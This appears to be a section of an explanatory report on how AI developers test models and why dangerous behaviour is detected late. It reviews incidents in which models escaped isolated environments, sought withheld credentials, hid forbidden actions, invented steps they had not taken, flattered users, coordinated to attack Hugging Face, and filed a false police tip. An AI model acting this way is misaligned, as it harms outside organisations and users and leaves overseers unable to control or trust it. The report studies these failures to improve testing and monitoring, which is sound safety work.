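The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence of consistent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's. But the team also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the findings, and staff got the model on 24 February 2026.

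### What staff saw afterwards

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. A researcher asked an early version of a model to stop one test run, and it also stopped every other user's similar runs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version publicly posted technical material it was preparing for a member of staff. Others searched for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in several cases obtained them. A few times, an early version took an action that it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

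In another incident, a model playing a user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The early version did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic had already deployed this version internally, so the test probably came too late to influence that decision.

Software that reviewed the model's work afterwards found attempts to get past a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. These attempts were most common when the model lacked access it needed for a task or when an outage blocked it, much like the invented company's failure in week 24. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts.

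Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored internal use. The automated auditor cannot easily simulate a very long session, and testers need many transcripts to see a rare behaviour even once. Only a few people could use the model, which limited the variety of work it was given. The one-day deadline also encouraged the team to focus on the most obvious failures.

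The replayed requests also could not include the riskier jobs that people would give a better model, because staff had written the requests for earlier models. Mythos Preview was more reliable, so once staff had it, they gave it more access and checked on it less often.

Anthropic had some warning, because it had seen loosely similar shortcuts during training. In the training Anthropic reviewed, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It gained some kind of extra access in about 0.2%. The company was concerned but could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work.

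In tests, every version of the model that staff used appeared less inclined to misbehave than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the greater risk to the model's abilities and the new uses they made possible. A model that takes reckless steps half as often as its predecessor will still do more damage if each step is three times as harmful. Someone who tested only how often the model misbehaved would have expected the risk to fall.

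Anthropic published its account on 7 April, so it found each of these incidents within six weeks. In response, it changed the model's training several times and added tests aimed at the behaviour and filters on data leaving the company. It also plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools its staff use. It warned partners against using the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

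The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but Anthropic had seen no severe incidents like the earlier ones. That is encouraging, although the final version had been in use for only part of the six weeks.

### An update that users liked in a trial

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that came before the release:

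| Check | Result or gap |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks for mathematics, programming, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly about harm from malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

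OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written principles for its models discouraged it. Managers had to weigh a few testers' doubts against good results from the benchmarks and the trial, and they released the update.

The trial was an especially poor check on this problem because it compared versions using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

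OpenAI's early explanation was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. If this explanation is correct, even a sycophancy test could have missed the problem unless OpenAI ran it on the model with all the changes combined.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The failure was probably easier to recognise because anyone having an ordinary conversation with the model could notice it.

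OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that it could block a release if testers judged that the model had problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when its metrics were good. It planned to let volunteers try some new versions before general release.

Flattery requires no new ability, so a better capability benchmark would not have prevented this failure.

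### A hacking test that reached another company

The failure with the most serious known effects on another organisation happened during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on an isolated computer. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

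METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

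According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

Impossible tasks were an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A broken benchmark item usually only lowers the highest possible score, but here such items gave very persistent agents a reason to look for other ways to pass.

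OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause of the attack, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Many already had their answers but expected a grader to reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI and METR agree that OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. METR based its explanation on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, but it had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

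OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour well before the attack. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide that it can continue |
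| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs nearly eight weeks before the company made that connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents were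 cooperating, although others in the company had seen the message board.

Much of this delay came after someone had noticed the behaviour. People at the invented company took two weeks to act on a clear test result. OpenAI's staff, who had partial, confusing observations spread across teams, took much longer. A more sensitive benchmark would not have brought those observations to the right people.

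Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI already used software to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

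The test resembled deployment in the ways that mattered for harm, because the agents worked for days on computers indirectly connected to other organisations. They had fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would have. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

This complicates attempts to shorten the lag before benchmarks register new capabilities by giving models larger computing budgets and fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI, agents with an unusually large reasoning budget were the main participants in the attack. Giving a model enough freedom to show a dangerous ability may also give it the opportunity to do harm.

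OpenAI responded by tightening isolation and requiring monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also began training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

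### Old incidents in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the real internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching its records.

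Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and described them on 30 July 2026. The scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

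The models' mistaken belief that everything was simulated does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, still attacked them. But the models never tried to do anything beyond the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack.

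In another test, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with some safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled, as was its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and it applies only to this kind of test. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

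Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Real websites and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites without sophisticated hacking. Some of the sites were run by American government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or permission, and got around limits on its web tool. Anthropic found that the cases it had identified had minimal effects, and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier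 break-ins.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form intended for the Philadelphia police, suggesting that it might have information. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

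The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates this to 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form. Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it.

Comparing this with the GPT-4o update suggests that detection depends heavily on who encounters the failure. Many ChatGPT users saw the flattery, and OpenAI was watching for their reactions. The false tip was in a spam folder, and the record of how it got there was in Anthropic's logs. Hugging Face noticed an attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

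Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut off live web access during internal tests.

That should prevent another false tip from the same kind of test. Copies of websites are safer to test on, but they may leave out things that affect a model's behaviour. Unless the copies are very good, a model may encounter some situations for the first time when a customer uses it on the real web.

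### Sorting the causes

Each of these incidents had several causes, as did the week-24 failure in the invented company, so the last column below is a judgement about what the testers or developers most clearly failed to anticipate.

| Incident | Time before discovery | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's reckless actions | Up to six weeks | A known tendency that greater ability made more harmful |
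| GPT-4o's sycophancy | About three days | A known tendency that no release test measured |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nine days, with earlier warnings | A new group ability, combined with a known tendency to cheat |
| Claude's break-ins during hacking tests | About seven months for the January case | A setting that testers thought was offline |
| False police tip | At most 81 days | A setting that allowed actions on real websites |

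The Hugging Face attack is the best example of a failure that depended on a new ability. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. ExploitGym scores each agent separately, so it could not have measured what they could do together. However, the agents had been cooperating for weeks, and some staff had seen them do it.

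In the other cases, measuring ability earlier would have made less difference. Anyone testing Claude's hacking skills already suspected that it could hack, and models could already fill in web forms. Anthropic held its 24-hour review because Mythos Preview seemed so capable. Knowing more about its abilities might have persuaded staff to give it less access, but the company also needed to know what the model would do when something blocked it in a long session.

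Some of these failures could therefore have happened even if benchmarks had registered the capability gains immediately. Developers can know a model has an ability and still misjudge how it tends to behave, the setting it operates in or what an early warning means.

### What the published incidents leave out

These incidents cannot show how often testing fails. The AI Security Institute's figure of nine cases in 43 runs is unusual because it has a clear denominator. Anthropic's rates for Mythos Preview cover only the internal use it monitored, and some count outputs while others count whole transcripts. Its monitoring software may also have missed cases, which would make the true rates higher. Dividing four break-ins by 481 million transcripts would be misleading because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

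Most of the evidence also comes from the companies responsible. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a partial exception. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, although it gave them free use of its models. But their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and the account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and how they responded, comes from OpenAI.

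OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that none of the removed information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

A company that searches its records thoroughly will report more failures than one that does not look, so the number of published incidents is a poor guide to which developer has the safest models. Anthropic found the January break-in only because it went back for transcripts that its first scan had missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the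 most serious ones.

Failures that testing catches are even harder to count, because companies have little reason to disclose problems they have already fixed. The 24-hour review caught Mythos Preview inventing steps in its work, and outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but judging how well its tests worked would also require knowing how many candidates it had rejected, and why.

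## How the size and timing of tests set the chance of late detection

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the behaviour that later worried the company most, partly because a one-day test produces too few transcripts to show rare events. Developers can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how large a test needs to be and how often to run it. The arithmetic depends on simplifying assumptions that real tests often violate in ways that make late detection more likely.

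### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time someone uses it. If the trials in a test are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no misbehaviour in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that a one-in-a-million behaviour would have appeared |
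|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 95% |

A model that passes 10,000 trials without failing could still fail up to 3,000 times in 10 million uses. A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in those trials, but users would meet it about ten times on average over the 10 million uses. Mythos Preview's clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so a reviewer would have needed more than 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

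The 3/n rule assumes that the tester notices every failure and that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Missed failures are easy to correct for. If the grading software catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Dependence between trials can raise the chance of missing a failure even more. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always makes the model misbehave and the rest never do. A tester who tries 10,000 different prompts will almost certainly find a bad one, but a tester who tries 100 prompts 100 times each will miss all the bad ones about nine times out of ten, even though both run 10,000 trials.

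### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of these differences between prompts. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts looks safe if the tester tries it once, but a prompt that does so once in a billion attempts is much safer. Their method uses this information to estimate the risk at a larger scale:

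1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Testers can sample many answers or, for one fixed answer, calculate the probability from the model's output.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test prompts that score at least ψ. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a line.
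4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, roughly the position of the riskiest prompt among n prompts in use. Convert that score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the last two rows are forecasts:

| Position of the prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

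Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, as a straight line in step 3 implies. A tester with 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful answers, but could still forecast that some prompt among 100,000 would produce a harmful answer once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others was to get such help. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

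The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers and the team searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

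Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 users each send a different prompt with a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will get such an answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The researchers tested jumps of up to about a thousandfold, whereas popular models answer billions of requests a day. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking it there would be too expensive. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts they represented, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a better model. Someone must also name the behaviour first, so the method can't predict a failure that nobody has thought of.

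### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test prompts resemble real ones by taking them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI cuts off a user's conversation with an older model after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Software then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and searches them for new kinds. After release, OpenAI can repeat the measurements on real traffic to see how well the test results predicted the model's behaviour.

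The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. It compared the replays with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual prompts did so in 7.

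The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they did no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning about these larger changes, although nobody knows in advance which kinds will change that much.

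The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

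Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but the result covers one fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the search after the fact.

Another advantage of replays is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests.

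Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and testing them on live systems can do real harm. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulation had the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, it fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. This method could be useful before an internal deployment in which staff give a model coding tools.

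Outside testers can replay public conversations instead. OpenAI used five of its models to regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. According to Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

However, the 3/n rule also limits replays. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of conversations, the rate that the rule gives for 100,000 clean trials. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance that it would appear is about 10%. Old conversations, like the requests that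 Anthropic replayed for Mythos Preview, may also never require a new ability.

### How long a gain waits for a test

Timing also matters, because even a very large test cannot reveal an ability until someone runs the test. Suppose a developer tests every T months and an ability arrives at a random moment between two tests. Each test detects the ability with probability s, independently of the others, and the results take L months to come back.

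The next test is T/2 months away on average. A test that succeeds with probability s needs 1/s attempts on average, so the developer waits through another 1/s − 1 intervals of T months. Adding the time for results gives:

Mean delay = T/2 + T(1/s − 1) + L = T(1/s − 1/2) + L

| Months between tests (T) | Chance that a test catches the ability (s) | Months for results (L) | Mean delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
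| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

If tests run every six months, halving their sensitivity adds six months to the mean delay. Some delays would be much longer. Three tests in a row would miss one ability in eight, and the developer would not learn of it until at least 19 months after it arrived.

A company might replace a thorough test every six months with a quick one every three. If the quick test catches only half as much, the mean delay rises from 4 months to 5.5. Halving both the interval and the sensitivity always adds a quarter of the original interval (T/4) to the mean delay, whatever the original sensitivity. In this example, faster results could recover at most one month of the added delay. The three-monthly test would have to catch two-thirds of abilities to match the mean delay of a perfect six-monthly test.

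Realistic values of L are often less than a month. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, estimates that automated comparisons take days and that more thorough tests for dangerous abilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings need investigation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should need only about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious successes. METR published its figure for an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, a month after partners got the model.

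Detection is late if the result arrives after people start using the model, so the mean delay alone does not give the chance of late detection. In the invented company, the model gained its ability in week 14 and staff began using it in week 18. If results take a week, only a test in the first three weeks after the gain can give a warning in time. A perfect test run every 12 weeks has a 3/12, or 25%, chance of falling within those three weeks, so detection would be late 75% of the time. Testing every six weeks would reduce that to 50%, and testing every three weeks to zero.

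A six-weekly test that catches half of all abilities would give a timely warning 25% of the time, the same as the perfect 12-weekly test. With a longer window, the more sensitive test does better. If the window were 12 weeks, the perfect test would always give a timely warning, while two of the six-weekly tests together would do so only 75% of the time.

### Repeating a test that cannot see the ability

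These figures are too optimistic if successive tests fail for the same reason. Suppose a test can show only a fraction q of abilities, however often the developer repeats it, and catches each of those with probability r per attempt. After k attempts, it has found this share:

q × [1 − (1 − r)^k]

Two tests can each have a 50% chance of catching an ability on the first attempt but differ in how much repeated attempts help. If a test can reveal every ability (q = 1) and has a 50% chance of doing so on each attempt (r = 0.5), three attempts catch 88% of abilities. A test that can reveal only half of them (q = 0.5), but always does so on the first attempt (r = 1), stays at 50% no matter how many attempts follow. The delay in detecting the other half lasts until someone changes the test.

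A saturated benchmark such as Cybench belongs to the second kind, so running it every week could not have shown that Mythos Preview was better than Claude Opus 4.6. Poor elicitation has a similar effect. The invented company's testers could have repeated their plain prompt every day from week 14 to week 20 without finding the ability.

METR has the same difficulty with its measure of task length, and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. More runs on those tasks would reduce random noise, but the measurement also needs longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer with money for another round of testing may therefore learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the old one.

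### How much room to leave

Testing intervals give a minimum size for the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed. In the worst case for a perfect test, a model reaches the alert level just after one test. The developer then learns about it T + L months later. If the ability doubles every d months, it grows in that time by a factor of:

B = 2^((T + L)/d)

The alert level must therefore be at least B times lower than the dangerous level. METR's time horizon provides a value for d. Like AISI's, it measures task length in human working time, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161. The estimate was 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

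Suppose a company tests every six months, waits a month for results, and considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous. That figure is invented, but it shows how much the choice of trend matters:

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 2.1 times | 19 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 3.1 times | 13 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 5.3 times | 7.6 hours |
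| 44 days (if the last figure halved) | 28 times | 1.4 hours |

The last row is hypothetical, but there is some reason to consider it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (as summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). That estimate does not establish that the doubling time for task length has halved. Outsiders also cannot check it fully, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

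The choice of trend matters less when tests are more frequent. With monthly tests and results in two weeks, the buffer would be about 1.3 times for a doubling time of 131 days and 1.4 times for 89 days.

A buffer cannot make up for an insensitive test, however. If each six-monthly test has only a 50% chance of detecting that a model has passed the alert level, the company needs five tests for a 97% chance of finding out. Five tests and the wait for results take 31 months, during which the ability would grow about 150-fold if it doubled every 131 days. This calculation is pessimistic because a test will usually become more likely to detect an ability as the ability grows.

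The buffer also has to cover measurement error. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, but the true value could plausibly have been as high as 729 minutes, 2.3 times the estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would lower the 13-hour alert level to about 5.6 hours, only slightly above METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also found the doubling times more reliable than the time horizons themselves. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days with the newer set.

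The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buffer that lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes could disappear after a small improvement.

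Some evidence suggests that a buffer based on METR's trend could be larger than necessary. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's measure with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the buffer would not change, because it is a ratio between two levels on the same scale. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October. If the danger depends on messy real work, the slower growth rate may be the better basis for the buffer.

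All these calculations also assume smooth growth. A developer that replaces one model with a much stronger one may cross the entire buffer in one step, and would then need to test during training to measure the capability levels in between.

### What should prompt a test

A calendar rule is simple and leads the developer to retest an old model with newer prompts and tools. But its buffer becomes too small if progress speeds up, and the developer must then enlarge the buffer or test more often.

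If a company schedules tests by training compute, it will test more often when that compute grows faster. For example, a company that tests whenever its training compute doubles will test every six months if compute grows fourfold a year, and every three months if it grows sixteenfold. But a rule based only on training compute would miss gains from better prompts and tools, such as those that Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

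The Frontier Model Forum describes a related use of compute, in which models below a set threshold can skip detailed tests. It makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. A small model of that kind could be dangerous in one field even if its compute and general scores are low.

An unexpected score can also prompt a test. The Forum suggests running quick benchmarks throughout training and investigating any unexpected jump. It also recommends looking closer at surprisingly low scores, since the test may be faulty or the model may be doing badly on purpose. These quick benchmarks have the same limits as any others, so a saturated one will not show a jump when capability rises.

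To prevent late detection, the best time to test a model is when staff first ask to use it. If they must wait for the results before using it, timing causes no delay in detection, and the chance of finding an ability late is the chance that the test misses it, 1 − s. Later changes, such as new tools or much larger token budgets, would need their own tests.

The Forum also describes limited deployments while testing continues, when early results suggest little risk. This can be reasonable if the danger comes from misuse by the general public, who do not yet have access. It is much less safe if the model might act on its own inside the company. The Forum adds that being able to withdraw a model quickly helps mainly with harm that builds up gradually.

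A combination of triggers covers more cases than any single trigger. A company could test before internal use, test again after a set increase in compute, and also test on a calendar date to cover cases the other two triggers missed.

### Lessons from aircraft and cancer screening

Engineers face a similar problem with cracks in aircraft. They estimate how long a crack takes to grow from detectable to dangerous, and plan several inspections within that time. If the growth takes 12,000 flights, inspecting every 4,000 gives three chances to find the crack. If each inspection has an independent 80% chance of finding it, fewer than one crack in a hundred would be missed all three times. Repeating the inspection doesn't help, however, if a bracket hides the crack from every inspector.

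A company could plan its AI tests in the same way. With a fourfold buffer and a doubling time of 131 days, a model would take 262 days to go from the alert level to the dangerous one. If each test takes two weeks to produce results, the company would have to test about every 83 days to complete three tests in that time.

The comparison breaks down because people understand the growth of cracks better than the growth of AI capabilities. Engineers can bend samples of the same metal in a laboratory until they crack, and measure how often inspectors find cracks of each size. AI developers have no comparable law of capability growth. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the year in which the trend starts, and a new training method can change how a model improves.

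Regular tests can make growth look slower than it is, as cancer screening shows. If slow tumours are detectable for two years before they cause symptoms, and fast ones for six months, a perfect yearly test will find all the slow tumours but only half of the fast ones. Doctors who looked only at the tumours found by screening would underestimate how fast cancer grows. AI testers could make the same mistake if they chose how often to test based on the abilities that their tests caught in time, because a fast-growing ability is more likely to reach users between tests.

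Doctors can correct for this because they screen many people and can count the cancers that appear between screenings. An AI company has only a few major models, often with similar training, so it learns much less from each miss. A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it, which a tumour can't do during a scan.

An AI developer that saved its checkpoints can run a new test on all of them, an advantage over doctors, who cannot go back and scan last year's patient with this year's machine. The results would show roughly when the ability became detectable and how many earlier tests had missed it.

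## What company policies and laws say about when to test

In their published safety policies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not promise to test every model before staff start using it, and the laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require such testing.

Some of these rules govern how often a company tests its models, and others govern how often it publishes reports. A company that tests every week could still publish only once a year, and quarterly reports could repeat old results. Only testing shortens the delay between a capability gain and its measurement, but reports let outsiders check for mistakes and learn about models that the public cannot use.

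### The first rules used numbers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The earliest of these policies tied testing to effective compute, a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. A model with four times the effective compute of an older one performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

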